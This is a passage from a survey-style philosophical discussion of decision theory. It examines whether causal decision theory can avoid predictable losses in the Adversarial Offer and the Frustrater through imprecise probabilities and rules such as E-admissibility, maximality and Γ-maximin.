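The more likely she thinks she is to buy a box, the less it is worth to her. If she is 90% sure that she will buy box 1 and 10% sure of box 2, the purchases are worth about −$0.06 and $1.44, so she prefers box 2. If she then becomes 90% sure that she will buy box 2, the values are reversed and she prefers box 1. The evidential expectations do not change, because each is calculated on the assumption that she buys that box.

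Rabinowicz describes the same instability in Death in Damascus, a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A man must choose between two places, and Death, who is good at predicting people's choices, is waiting in one of them. Whichever place he leans towards becomes the place where he most expects to find Death. Such cases show that act probabilities can matter to a causal theorist, which Spohn denies in his argument from uselessness. One could also take them as a reason to reject act probabilities, since without them the man has no changing forecast to respond to. A more modest theorist could accept that people have act probabilities and object only to using them in choice.

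Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis and most of the arguments for it. He warns that it would create a gap in a person's probabilities whenever she deliberated, and that such gaps threaten the foundations of Bayesian theory, including the usual formula for conditional probability. A buyer who follows the thesis does have to give up that formula for her own options, because it divides by P(A), the probability that she takes option A, and she has no such probability.

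She can instead treat conditional probability as basic, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did in the 1920s. This seems reasonable in the Adversarial Offer. If the seller predicts by running a copy of her program and then tossing coins, she can work out how likely he is to have predicted a choice, given that she makes it, without any view about how likely she is to make it.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, replies that Hájek has not shown that deliberation welcomes prediction. She considers someone who has kept about 30% of her exercise resolutions and is deciding whether to train for a marathon. Another person is ready to train, but has only a 30% chance of getting a place through the lottery. If the first person treats her record as she would treat the lottery odds, she treats something that is up to her as if it were not. Vavova concludes that a forecast of one's own act has a different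 role in deliberation from the lottery odds, not that a deliberating person cannot have one.

The case for denying probabilities to one's own acts does little to support a causalist who denies them to states. The buyer can choose whether to buy a box, but she has no control over what the seller predicted yesterday. Even if she should ignore any forecast of her own choice when deciding what to do, she needs a separate reason to ignore it when judging what is in the boxes.

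### How much of the dispute is verbal

Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that much of the disagreement is about words. In Ramsey's theory, a degree of belief is a disposition to choose some gambles over others. If an agent is deciding whether to accept a gamble, a side bet on her accepting it just adds a reward to one of her choices. It doesn't show how likely she thought she was to accept, so the thesis holds within Ramsey's model.

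One can easily build a model in which the thesis fails. Liu and Price imagine an agent who carries a digital assistant that estimates her choices from her past behaviour. If we count its estimates as her own probabilities whenever she has none, she has probabilities for her acts while she deliberates. Liu and Price think Joyce's model differs from Ramsey's mainly in its labels. Joyce treats a strengthening intention as partly a belief about what one will do, while Ramsey allows such a belief only after one has formed the intention.

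According to Liu and Price, both sides accept what Joyce calls evidential autonomy, the principle that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price trace it to the way people normally answer questions about their own minds. When a woman is asked whether she believes it is raining, she thinks about the weather instead of examining her beliefs. When she is asked what she is going to do, she thinks about what would be best to do.

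This may settle the dispute about ordinary choices, but the buyer still has to decide what to believe about the boxes. If her growing intention to buy box 1 raises her probability that the seller predicted it, the proof applies to her whether or not we call the intention a belief. If evidential autonomy allows her to ignore her inclinations even here, she has no basis for choosing a particular value of p₁. She can infer from the seller's accuracy only that p₁ lies between 0.125 (its value when q₁ is zero) and 0.75 (its value when q₁ is one).

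### What is left for a causal theory

A causalist who accepts the thesis could hold that her theory neither requires nor forbids buying a box in the Adversarial Offer. Causal dominance would still require taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it does not rank the options the seller offers, and without state probabilities those options have no causal values to compare.

The thesis would also leave causal decision theory without advice in many cases that don't involve a seller of boxes. Suppose a woman believes that a certain gene causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. If she thinks smokers are more likely to carry the gene, the thesis implies that she has no probability for carrying it while she decides whether to smoke, even though she may have had one yesterday and her doctor may still have one. She can use dominance to decide whether to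 smoke, but if her choice also involved a gamble on whether she had the gene, she would have no expected values to compare.

She could instead use the set of all distributions that give every prediction a probability of at least 0.125, since her act-conditional probabilities rule out the others. Rabinowicz represents complete uncertainty in a similar way, as the set of all probabilities from zero to one. But this does not follow from Levi's version of the thesis, which says that the set of permissible distributions over an agent's options should be empty, not that it should include every distribution. If the buyer keeps her act-conditional probabilities, every distribution over the predictions that fits them determines a distribution over her acts, so the set of distributions over the predictions would have to be empty too. A causalist who prefers a set needs a further reason to treat a missing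 probability as an imprecise one. She also needs a rule for choosing with the set, such as E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in it.

Levi himself favours using only probabilities conditional on the options. A buyer who does so declines the Adversarial Offer. Levi acknowledges that this gives the same expected values as evidential decision theory, although his version assigns no probabilities to acts. He therefore sees the thesis as a challenge to causal decision theory rather than a way to rescue it.

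Levi reads the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem as the probability of each choice given the corresponding prediction. To work out the probability of each prediction given a choice, the agent would need unconditional probabilities for the predictions, and those would give her probabilities for her own acts. Levi therefore concludes that this is not a proper decision problem, rather than that people should take one box. His objection does not apply to a seller who runs a copy of the buyer's program, because running the copy directly gives the probability of each prediction given her choice.

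### Spohn's argument for taking one box

Spohn also came to use act-conditional probabilities in Newcomb's problem, but he claims to do so as a causal theorist. He had argued for taking both boxes since 1976 but changed his mind by 2012, writing that "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". Spohn still keeps act probabilities out of ordinary decision models, though he describes his attitude to the principle as more sophisticated than before. His models contain a separate probability distribution for each course of action instead of a single distribution.

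His new argument distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it. He uses "decision" to mean the whole combination of beliefs, desires and intention that leads to the act. He explains the distinction with Gregory Kavka's 1983 puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks.

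If she leaves the decision until noon, she will have no reason to drink, and it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to the night before. Spohn points out that the scientist asked her to decide by midnight. An early decision would cause both the scanner's reading and the later act of drinking. Since $10,000 is worth more to her than avoiding a few hours of illness, she should decide to drink, and then drink without reconsidering.

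Spohn proposes that Newcomb's problem has the same structure, in which the agent's decision to take one box causes both the prediction and her act. In a causal diagram that omits the decision, an arrow would seem to run backwards from the act to the prediction. Spohn takes this arrow to represent the correlation that the decision creates between them, not an influence on the past. He thinks the agent should take this correlation into account, which gives one box the higher expected value.

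He does not extend this treatment to every correlation. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he thinks a person with the desire should smoke, because abstaining would not protect her. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, it would be rational not to have the desire, and therefore not to smoke. The decision, or the desire behind it, causes the bad outcome only in the second case.

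If we apply Spohn's proposal to the Adversarial Offer, the decision to buy a box helps cause the seller to leave it empty, so the buyer declines. The toxin puzzle also gives the proposal a motivation unrelated to predictable buyers losing money. Whether the proposal preserves causal dominance remains doubtful.

If the agent made her decision before the prediction and thereby influenced it, the prediction was not independent of that decision, so causal dominance does not tell her to decide on both boxes. But she may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that she could have been committed to taking one box all along, just as people can believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. Deliberation would reveal her commitment instead of creating it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

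Ellery Eells had earlier proposed a different causal structure, in which an unknown factor causes both the prediction and the agent's decision. An agent who knows her own beliefs, desires and intention learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so she should take both boxes. This structure fits someone who makes up her mind only after the prediction. Advising her to take one box gives up causal dominance among the acts she can still choose.

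Spohn's proposal therefore keeps dominance for decisions made early enough to influence the predictor, but loses it for a choice made afterwards. The same problem arises in the Adversarial Offer. When the seller runs a copy of the buyer's program, the program causes both his prediction and her choice, much as Spohn's account requires. But he filled the boxes yesterday, so a decision she first makes today cannot have caused him to leave one empty.

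## When the evidence does not support one distribution

Even if a deliberating buyer should have no probabilities for her own acts, she needs a separate reason to have none for what the seller predicted yesterday. Borchert (2023) offers one in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*. A person's beliefs should fit her evidence, and in problems like the Adversarial Offer her evidence doesn't single out a distribution over the predictions. Orthodox causal decision theory needs such a distribution to calculate anything, so on this view it never implies that she should buy a box.

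### Evidence that settles one probability and leaves another open

Borchert calls evidence unspecific if it doesn't justify a precise probability for a proposition. In one of his examples, which comes from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems absurd to insist on a number for the probability that the next thing will be toothpaste.

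Some probabilities are hard to state only because they take calculation. Suppose the bag holds nine dice, three with six sides, three with eight and three with ten. Hardly anyone knows offhand how likely they are all to land below 3, but you can work it out with pen and paper as (1/3)³ × (1/4)³ × (1/5)³, or one in 216,000. Calculation doesn't help with the jellyfish. Elga nevertheless argued that rational people have precise probabilities in such cases, while Levi and Joyce have both held that precision is the wrong response to such evidence.

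Evidence can also be specific about one probability and unspecific about another. In an example that Borchert takes from Scott Sturgeon, an opaque box contains coloured balls, some of them with red spots. Exactly three balls are blue, and one of those three has a red spot. Someone draws a ball. If it is blue, the probability that it has a red spot is ⅓. Without that supposition, the probability is

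P(red spot) = P(blue) × ⅓ + P(not blue) × P(red spot | not blue),

and nobody has told her how many balls there are or how many of the others have spots.

A predictor's track record seems to leave the agent in the same position. Borchert thinks that if she has seen a detailed record of 10,000 cases, she can have precise probabilities for each prediction conditional on each act. In the Adversarial Offer, those probabilities gave the equation p₁ = 0.125 + 0.625q₁, where p₁ is the probability that the seller predicted box 1 and q₁ is the probability that she will buy box 1. The seller's accuracy determines the two decimals but not q₁, just as the description of the blue balls doesn't determine the proportion of balls that are blue.

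Borchert applies this first to Newcomb's problem. He thinks 0.5 is the only probability the agent could give to the million being in the opaque box without being arbitrary, and that even 0.5 is unjustified because she doesn't have equally good evidence on each side. She can still calculate evidential expectations. If the predictor is right 51% of the time, they are $510,000 for taking one box and $491,000 for taking both. But she has no causal values to compare.

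Borchert credits the central point to Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first appeared in 1975). Nozick had presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between dominance and maximising expected value. According to Borchert, Levi objected that Nozick had assumed act-conditional probabilities. One could instead use unconditional probabilities of the states, but the problem is underspecified, so the agent cannot maximise expected value in that sense.

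### The Frustrater

Borchert uses this reasoning to defend the causal theory against the Frustrater, Spencer and Wells's case of two boxes and an envelope. These are the payoffs:

| | Predicted box A | Predicted box B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The two boxes together contain $100 in every column. Their causal values therefore sum to $100 under any distribution, and at least one box has a causal value of $50 or more, so the envelope never has the highest causal value. Spencer and Wells hold that the envelope is the only rational choice and conclude that the orthodox theory is false. Their proof has the same form as Oesterheld and Conitzer's, with the envelope replacing the option of declining.

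Borchert grants that there is a good case for taking the envelope. People who always take it get $40 each time, and people who always take a box usually get nothing. He thinks neither of the two replies causalists give when one-boxers boast of their winnings in Newcomb's problem works here. One, from Lewis, is that two-boxers never had the chance of a million. But envelope-takers typically choose among $40, $50 and $50, and box-takers among $40, $0 and $100, so the options total $140 for each group.

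The other reply imagines Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Almost everyone agrees that a person who can see the money should take both boxes. People who take only one anyway would still end up richer, so being richer doesn't prove they chose more wisely. Neither the Frustrater nor the Adversarial Offer has a transparent version. In the Frustrater, anyone sensible would take the fullest container and falsify the prediction. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer would buy a full box, and the seller would be wrong every time.

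Borchert accepts that taking the envelope is reasonable but disputes that causal decision theory implies otherwise. He begins with a version that has no predictor, in which the agent knows only that the boxes contain $100 between them. Because she has no evidence about how the money is divided, he thinks it would be irrational for her to settle on precise probabilities, and that this is why taking the envelope and taking either box all seem reasonable. He argues that adding someone who predicts her choice still leaves her without justified unconditional probabilities. The boxes therefore have no causal value to compare with the envelope's $40, and causal decision theory does not imply that taking the envelope is irrational.

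Borchert says in a footnote that he thinks these considerations also apply to Oesterheld and Conitzer's case. If they do, the buyer has no precise value for p₁, and therefore none for box 1's causal value, 2 − 3p₁. The seller's accuracy still limits p₁ to between 0.125 and 0.75, so box 1 is worth between −$0.25 and +$1.625. Since that range includes both losses and gains, she cannot tell from it whether buying the box is better than keeping her money.

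### A better box under every distribution

The obvious objection is that the buyer doesn't need to know which distribution is right, because the proof shows that under every distribution, some box is better than declining.

Borchert replies by distinguishing two principles. Under one, which he calls Credal Dominance, it is irrational to choose an option if another has a higher causal value under every coherent distribution. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one under every distribution, so Credal Dominance recommends both boxes even to someone who has no distribution. The principle is equivalent to causal dominance. An option that is better in every state has a higher average under every distribution, and the converse holds because a distribution may give any single state a probability of 1.

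No single box in the Frustrater is better than the envelope under every distribution. Box A is better under some and box B under others. To condemn the envelope, one would need a principle that Borchert calls Bad Dominance: an option is irrational if, in every state, there is some other option that does better, even if it is a different one each time. He refutes it with this example:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
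|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $10 | $10 |
| First gamble | $11 | $0 |
| Second gamble | $0 | $11 |

A different gamble beats the safe option in each state, but only someone who gives one of the states a probability above 10/11 should gamble. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who faces much the same choice. She can get home by ferry or by one of two highways. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is far slower, but she doesn't know which is which. She would be foolish to reject the ferry just because one of the highways is faster.

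Borchert is right about Bad Dominance, but his example differs from the Adversarial Offer in an important way. Suppose the buyer can't choose between two distributions. One fits certainty that she will buy box 1, and the other fits certainty that she will buy box 2. The causal values are:

| | p₁ = 0.75, p₂ = 0.125 | p₁ = 0.125, p₂ = 0.75 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | +$1.625 | +$0.6875 |
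| Buy box 2 | +$1.625 | −$0.25 | +$0.6875 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the $10 and $11 example, the safe option is sensible because it does best on average. If the states are equally likely, it is worth $10 and each gamble is worth $5.50. In the Adversarial Offer, declining does worst on average. An average of two distributions is itself a distribution, so the proof applies to it too, and a buyer will still prefer a box to declining, whatever weights they give the candidate distributions.

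The example therefore does not refute a narrower principle, on which an option is irrational if, under every distribution, some alternative has a higher causal value. This principle permits the safe option, which is best at even odds, but rules out declining the Adversarial Offer. Borchert acknowledges a related consequence, that E-admissibility, which permits only options that are best under some distribution, cannot permit the envelope. He can reject the narrower principle by arguing that the evidence supports no weights for averaging, but then his case depends on that claim about evidence, and the refutation of Bad Dominance adds little.

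### Could her beliefs be precise after all?

Some theorists would give the buyer a distribution. Gustafsson's *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* discusses the Laplace Rule, which assigns equal probabilities to the states for which an agent has none and then maximises expected value. If each of the seller's three predictions gets ⅓, buying either box has an expected gain of $1.

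Borchert answers that using equal probabilities liberally would mean that evidence is never unspecific, and that any view the agent has about her own choice would break the symmetry they depend on. The results also depend on how one divides up the states. If the buyer first asks whether one box is full or both, and gives each answer a probability of ½, buying either box has an expected value of $1.25 instead of $1. This would ordinarily count against the rule, but in the Adversarial Offer she buys a box either way. Borchert therefore needs none of the distributions to be reasonable, rather than several to be equally reasonable.

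The buyer might instead derive her state probabilities from her act probabilities and the seller's accuracy. Borchert objects that these probabilities are as unstable as those in Death in Damascus. He also thinks it is bad reasoning to treat how likely one is to do something as a reason for or against doing it. Joyce agrees that this is bad reasoning, but holds that at equilibrium the buyer's beliefs about where the money is justify her indifference between the boxes. Borchert replies that she would lose those beliefs if she lost her act probabilities, so Joyce's justification is the same bad reasoning with one more step. He admits that this reply isn't decisive.

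One of Borchert's examples shows a drawback of accepting it. A friendly and very reliable predictor puts $100 in a black box if he expects the agent to take that box, or $10 in a silver box if he expects her to take the silver one, and leaves the other box empty. She likes shiny things, so she is 95% sure that she will take the silver box. If the predictor never errs, the silver box has a causal value of $9.50 and the black box $5. Borchert thinks she should take the black box, because she should ignore how likely she is to choose each option when she assesses them. He concedes that this is counterintuitive when she is overwhelmingly confident that the silver box holds $10 and the black box nothing. It should trouble a causalist in particular, because the contents are already fixed and she would be taking the box she believes is empty.

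The remaining way to make her beliefs precise is to describe the case more fully. Borchert holds that a fuller description would revive the counterexample only if the evidence justifies precise unconditional probabilities, those probabilities are stable, and the envelope is still the only rational choice. If a friend has peeked into one box and found it empty, the agent should take the other. If the Frustrater was lazy and tossed a coin to decide which box would get the $100, each box is worth $50 and taking the envelope is a mistake. Borchert conjectures that the envelope will always lose its appeal once the probabilities are precise and stable, though he can't prove it, and he challenges his opponents to find an exception.

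A sufficiently detailed track record looks like one. Imagine that the buyer in the Adversarial Offer sees the following list of the seller's last 10,000 customers:

| | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought box 1 | 3,300 | 550 | 550 | 4,400 |
| Bought box 2 | 550 | 3,300 | 550 | 4,400 |
| Declined | 150 | 150 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Total | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

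Each row shows the usual accuracy of 75%, but the bottom row also shows how often the seller made each prediction. If the buyer has no reason to think she differs from the earlier customers, it gives her unconditional probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 without her having to forecast her own choice. Each box then has a causal value of $0.80. The same list shows that customers who bought a box lost 25 cents on average, so declining is as attractive as ever. Her probabilities are also stable, provided she follows Borchert's advice and doesn't let her inclinations alter them.

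Borchert could reply that she does differ from the average customer. She knows a good deal about her own habits of mind, which affect the seller's predictions, and this evidence may be both unspecific and weightier than the averages. That is plausible for many buyers, but less so the more the earlier customers resembled her, and we can describe a case in which they resembled her closely.

### Blaming the beliefs

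An opponent may ignore the evidence and stipulate that the buyer has a precise distribution. The buyer will then follow the causal theory and lose money. Borchert replies, "garbage in, garbage out". If precise probabilities are irrational here, the story shows only that someone with irrational beliefs does badly by following the theory, which is no reason to blame the theory.

Decision theorists often say that their subject concerns the beliefs an agent has, whether or not she ought to have them. Borchert agrees that she should decide by her own beliefs, but he argues that when we judge a theory by its results, we should imagine people whose beliefs fit their evidence. Such judgments already depend on facts beyond the agent's beliefs. When we imagine the one-boxer finding a million dollars, we assume that the predictor is in fact reliable, since her believing it wouldn't fill the box. If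 decision theory demands only internal coherence, the Frustrater case couldn't be a counterexample either, because taking boxes from the Frustrater for ever is not incoherent.

This is a fair rule for judging theories, but it is hard to apply to a proof that covers every distribution. We usually blame a loss on someone's beliefs when better beliefs would have prevented it. If a man drives to a closed shop because he misread the opening hours, we blame his mistake and not the principle of going to shops when they are open. Different beliefs wouldn't help the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, because she would buy a box whatever probabilities she had. Her beliefs also aren't enough to produce the loss, since someone who follows evidential decision theory and has the same distribution would decline.

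Borchert can still say that the buyer's beliefs are too precise. If he is right, the generality of the proof doesn't count against him, since it covers only beliefs that nobody facing the seller should have. But his defence then fails completely if even one rational buyer has a justified distribution, because the proof will apply to her and he can't blame the result on unjustified beliefs. The buyer who has seen the list of 10,000 customers could well be such a buyer.

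### A theory without a verdict

If Borchert is right about the evidence, the causal theory doesn't require the buyer to purchase a box, but it doesn't forbid it either. She can buy box 1 on a whim without violating the theory. If half of the people in her position buy, the seller makes an average of 12.5 cents per person, half of what he makes from each orthodox buyer.

The theory's lack of guidance also does not rule out the sure loss in Oesterheld and Conitzer's version with the $0.20 opt-out. On Monday the buyer may predict what she will do at Tuesday's sale. If she leaves the sale in place, her expected loss is $0.25 if she will buy a box and nothing if she will decline, so she should pay the fee if she thinks she is more than 80% likely to buy. Because the theory does not tell her what to do on Tuesday, it gives her no reason to put that probability at 80% or lower.

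Borchert concedes that the theory is incomplete, in the sense that there may be rational choices it doesn't endorse. This doesn't worry him much, since any theory of rational choice may have a limited domain, and he thinks causal decision theory shouldn't apply where precise unconditional probabilities are unjustified. That is a reasonable answer to the objection that the theory gives bad advice, but it doesn't help a buyer decide whether to spend her dollar.

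Spencer and Wells also give no recommendation, but they don't rely on any claim about evidence. They hold that causal value bears on a choice only if the agent has "stable access" to it. She has stable access if she is in a position to know which option has the highest causal value, and is still in a position to know this on the supposition that she chooses that option. In Newcomb's problem she has stable access, and she should take both boxes. In the Frustrater she doesn't, because each option looks inferior once she supposes that she will take it. The same is true in the Adversarial Offer, so their rule doesn't recommend buying. It wouldn't recommend buying to the customer with the list either, which is an advantage over Borchert's argument. However, they too would need a further rule to recommend declining.

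They also give up causal dominance, because of a case they call the Semi-Frustrater. An agent presses a white or a black button with either hand and receives the contents of the matching box. A predictor has put $100 in the box he expected her not to choose and nothing in the other. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. The predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but only 50% reliable about left-handed ones, so right-handers average $15 and left-handers $50. Yet pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than with the left, whatever the boxes contain.

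Spencer and Wells conclude that it is rational to use the left hand. A causalist can't agree with them by appealing to unspecific evidence, because dominance rules out both left-handed presses without using probabilities. If she keeps dominance, she has to accept that people who follow her theory will be $35 poorer on average, much as she accepts that two-boxers end up with less. She can't explain the difference by saying that left-handers have more money available, since everyone could have obtained $105 by pressing the correct button with the right hand.

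### Adding a rule for the silent cases

Borchert describes his position as a handoff to principles that don't need precise probabilities. A cautious causalist could accept causal dominance for everyone, Credal Dominance for people with imprecise beliefs, and maximising causal value for people with precise ones. She would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but get no advice about the Frustrater. A bolder causalist could add a rule such as Γ-maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected values and can recommend the envelope.

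More recent defences and criticisms have set aside the argument from evidence. Solomon's 2025 defence keeps a single distribution and relies on risk aversion. Borchert himself returned to the Frustrater in *Newcomb, Frustrated* (2024), where he and Jack Spencer ask whether any theory can recommend both the envelope there and two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They combine the two problems. The agent may take box A, box B or an envelope, or she may pay $20 for the same envelope. One predictor distributes $200 between the boxes in the Frustrater's usual way. The envelope holds $40, and a second predictor has added another $40 to it and to each box if he expected her to pay.

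If the predictors never err, people who pay end up with $60, people who take the envelope for free end up with $40, and people who take a box end up with nothing. So evidential decision theory recommends paying. Under any distribution over states, though, the causal expected value of paying is $20 lower than that of taking the envelope for free, and that of one of the boxes is at least $60 higher. Taking the free envelope is not the best option under either theory, or under any weighted average of the values they assign.

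Borchert and Spencer argue that taking the envelope without paying $20 is rational if two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope in the Frustrater case are both rational. Without the boxes, paying because payers tend to find more money would be like one-boxing, and doubling the money in the boxes doesn't make them any less frustrating. Theories by Gallow and Spencer give the desired answers in the two original problems but fail in the combined problem, where Gallow's recommends the boxes and Spencer's recommends paying.

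A causalist who gives up the single distribution has more permissible options. Causal dominance rules out paying, but without causal values, she may take the free envelope or either box. If she then applies Γ-maximin to the set of all distributions, she takes the free envelope, because its lowest expected value is $40, compared with $20 for paying and $0 for either box.

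## Choosing a decision rule for a set of distributions

A buyer without a single distribution over the seller's predictions can't maximise expected value, though she may still know something about the boxes. Decision theorists usually model her beliefs with a set of distributions (also called a representor or credal set) containing every distribution compatible with her evidence. Each distribution gives each option a causal value, so an option has a range of causal values, and she needs a rule for choosing between ranges. Theorists have proposed several rules, which lead to different choices in the Adversarial Offer even when the buyer's beliefs are the same. Borchert applies some of these rules to the Frustrater, but we calculated the figures below for the Adversarial Offer ourselves.

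### Which distributions belong in the set

The widest possible set contains every distribution over the three predictions. It suits a buyer who knows the payoffs but nothing about the seller's skill. The probability p₁ that the seller predicted box 1 can then be anything from 0 to 1, so the causal value of box 1 (2 − 3p₁) ranges from −$1 to +$2.

A narrower set makes use of the seller's accuracy. It starts from the three act-conditional distributions:

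| Supposing that she will | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Buy box 2 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Decline | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

If she has no view about which of these she will do, she can include every mixture of the three rows. These mixtures are all the distributions that give each prediction a probability of at least 0.125, and across them each box is worth between −$0.25 and +$1.625.

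The narrow set models the buyer better, because she believes that the seller is 75% accurate. Given that belief, she cannot be certain that he predicted box 1, whatever she thinks about her own choice. But the wide set is useful for checking whether a verdict depends on her knowing his accuracy.

Some critics doubt that a set of distributions can have such exact boundaries. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, discuss the suggestion that the boundaries should be soft, so that some distributions belong to the set more than others. The buyer could not then escape the offer, because the degrees of membership would act as weights, the weighted distributions would average to a single one, and the proof that she must buy a box would apply to it. Grünwald and Halpern answer that hard boundaries are natural in some problems, for instance when the agent knows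 certain conditional probabilities exactly. The narrow set meets this condition as long as the buyer has no doubts about the seller's accuracy or how his errors are distributed.

### Three rules without a predictor

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three of the rules on a small example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. One gamble pays 1 unit of utility in the first of two states and nothing in the second. Another pays 1 in the second state and nothing in the first. The third option pays 0.4 in both. The agent's set contains every distribution that gives the first state a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, so each gamble's expected value is also between 0.25 and 0.75.

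- E-admissibility permits either gamble, since each is best under some distribution in the set, but not the sure option, because one of the gambles is always worth at least 0.5.
- Maximality permits an option unless some one alternative is better under every distribution in the set. It permits all three options.
- Γ-maximin requires the sure option, whose lowest expected value is 0.4 against 0.25 for each gamble.

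When the set contains only one distribution, all three rules amount to maximising expected value. They can disagree only when it contains more than one, and they do so here even though nobody is predicting anything. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) discusses the same rules among several that were already well known to people who work with imprecise probabilities. None of them was invented to answer the Adversarial Offer, so a causalist who adopts one is not being ad hoc merely by doing so, though she still has to say why she prefers it to the others.

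### E-admissibility

The proof against the orthodox buyer applies to every distribution in both sets. Declining is not the best option under any of them, so E-admissibility requires her to buy a box. She may choose either one, and she loses 25 cents on average whichever she buys.

Levi proposed the rule in the 1970s for people who suspend judgement between several distributions. He regarded each distribution in the set as a permissible basis for calculating expected values. If an option is best under none of them, people can't defend choosing it on any view of the states that they take seriously. Declining is such an option for the buyer. The distributions are like the differing opinions of committee members, and Schervish and colleagues trace a forerunner of the rule to Leonard Savage's work on group decisions.

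The members disagree, however, about what to do instead. Those who are confident that the seller predicted box 1 want to buy box 2 and think that buying box 1 is worse than declining. Those who are confident that he predicted box 2 want to buy box 1 and think that buying box 2 is worse than declining. A real committee might well compromise by declining. E-admissibility rules out this compromise because no member ranks it first, even if every member ranks it second.

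Levi's full theory includes some caution, but it applies too late to stop the causalist from buying a box. As Schervish and colleagues explain, Levi applied E-admissibility first and then used further considerations, such as security, to choose among the remaining options. Declining is the most secure option in the offer, but E-admissibility has already ruled it out, and the two boxes tie. The causalist ends up buying because she applies Levi's rule to unconditional probabilities for the seller's predictions. Levi rejected such probabilities, so he would not have bought a box himself.

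Schervish and colleagues give a more technical reason for preferring E-admissibility. They construct two sets of distributions that differ by a single distribution at the edge. Under that distribution, three options tie for best at 0.2, and one of them is not best under any other distribution in either set. E-admissibility permits this option with the larger set and forbids it with the smaller one. Γ-maximin and maximality can't distinguish the two sets, because they rely on comparing options two at a time. So a person's choices reveal more about her beliefs if she follows E-admissibility. This helps anyone who wants to measure beliefs by observing choices, but it gives the buyer little reason to spend her dollar.

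They also prove that none of the three rules exposes an agent to a Dutch book, a combination of bets that is sure to lose money. A bet is favourable if the rule requires her to accept it when her only alternative is no bet. If several favourable bets together lost money in every state, their total would have a negative expected value under any distribution in her set. At least one of the bets would then have a negative expected value under that distribution too, so the rule would not have required her to accept it.

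The theorem doesn't protect the buyer, because neither box is a favourable bet. If the seller offered her only one of the boxes in the payoff table, E-admissibility would let her refuse it, since declining is better if p₁ is above ⅔. She could also refuse the other box if it were offered alone. The rule requires her to buy only when both are for sale. If she knows that she will follow the rule on Tuesday, she expects to lose $0.25, so she pays the $0.20 opt-out fee on Monday, as an orthodox buyer does. That is a sure loss, but it depends on her predicting her own later choice, and the theorem doesn't involve such predictions.

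### Maximality

Maximality avoids the odd result that she may refuse each box separately but not both. Both sets contain distributions under which box 1 is worse than declining, and others under which box 2 is. Neither purchase is better than declining under every distribution in either set, so she may decline. She may also buy either box, because declining isn't better under every distribution.

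Blackwell (2023) points out in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles* that maximality and E-admissibility differ only when there are more than two options. The case for maximality is that a person should reject an option only when she can name a better one. The statistician Peter Walley appears to endorse the rule, and it fits well with Borchert's objection to Bad Dominance, the principle that condemns an option if each state has a different alternative that beats it. Borchert credits a reviewer, in a footnote, with suggesting much the same rule for the Frustrater. He notes that it would not satisfy Spencer and Wells, because it permits the boxes as well as the envelope. It also wouldn't satisfy someone worried about the seller, because a buyer can follow maximality, buy a box every time and lose as much as an orthodox buyer.

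Whether maximality permits her to decline also depends on her other options. If she could choose between the boxes by tossing a coin that the seller could not foresee, the toss would have a causal value of at least fifty cents under every distribution, so maximality would forbid her to decline. This is an instance of a theorem of Walley's, which Schervish and colleagues extend. Maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options when an agent can randomize among her options and her set of distributions is closed. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the offer, the seller can foresee any such toss, and the two rules still permit different options.

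### Γ-maximin

Γ-maximin requires her to decline under either set. The lowest causal value of a purchase is −$1 with the wide set and −$0.25 with the narrow one, while declining is worth $0 under every distribution.

The best-known argument for it begins with choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and someone draws one ball. Many people would rather win $100 if it is red than if it is black. The same people would often rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. Γ-maximin fits both if the set contains every possible proportion:

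| Bet that wins $100 | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 |

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 which conditions on preferences lead to this rule. One condition, about hedging, is that a person who is indifferent between two gambles should like a fifty-fifty mixture of them at least as much as either. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, the chance of winning a bet on black or a bet on yellow depends on the urn's contents, but tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back gives a one-third chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Another condition is that mixing two gambles with the same sure amount, in the same proportion, should not change which one she prefers. Anyone who satisfies these conditions and a few standard ones chooses as if she were applying Γ-maximin to some set of distributions.

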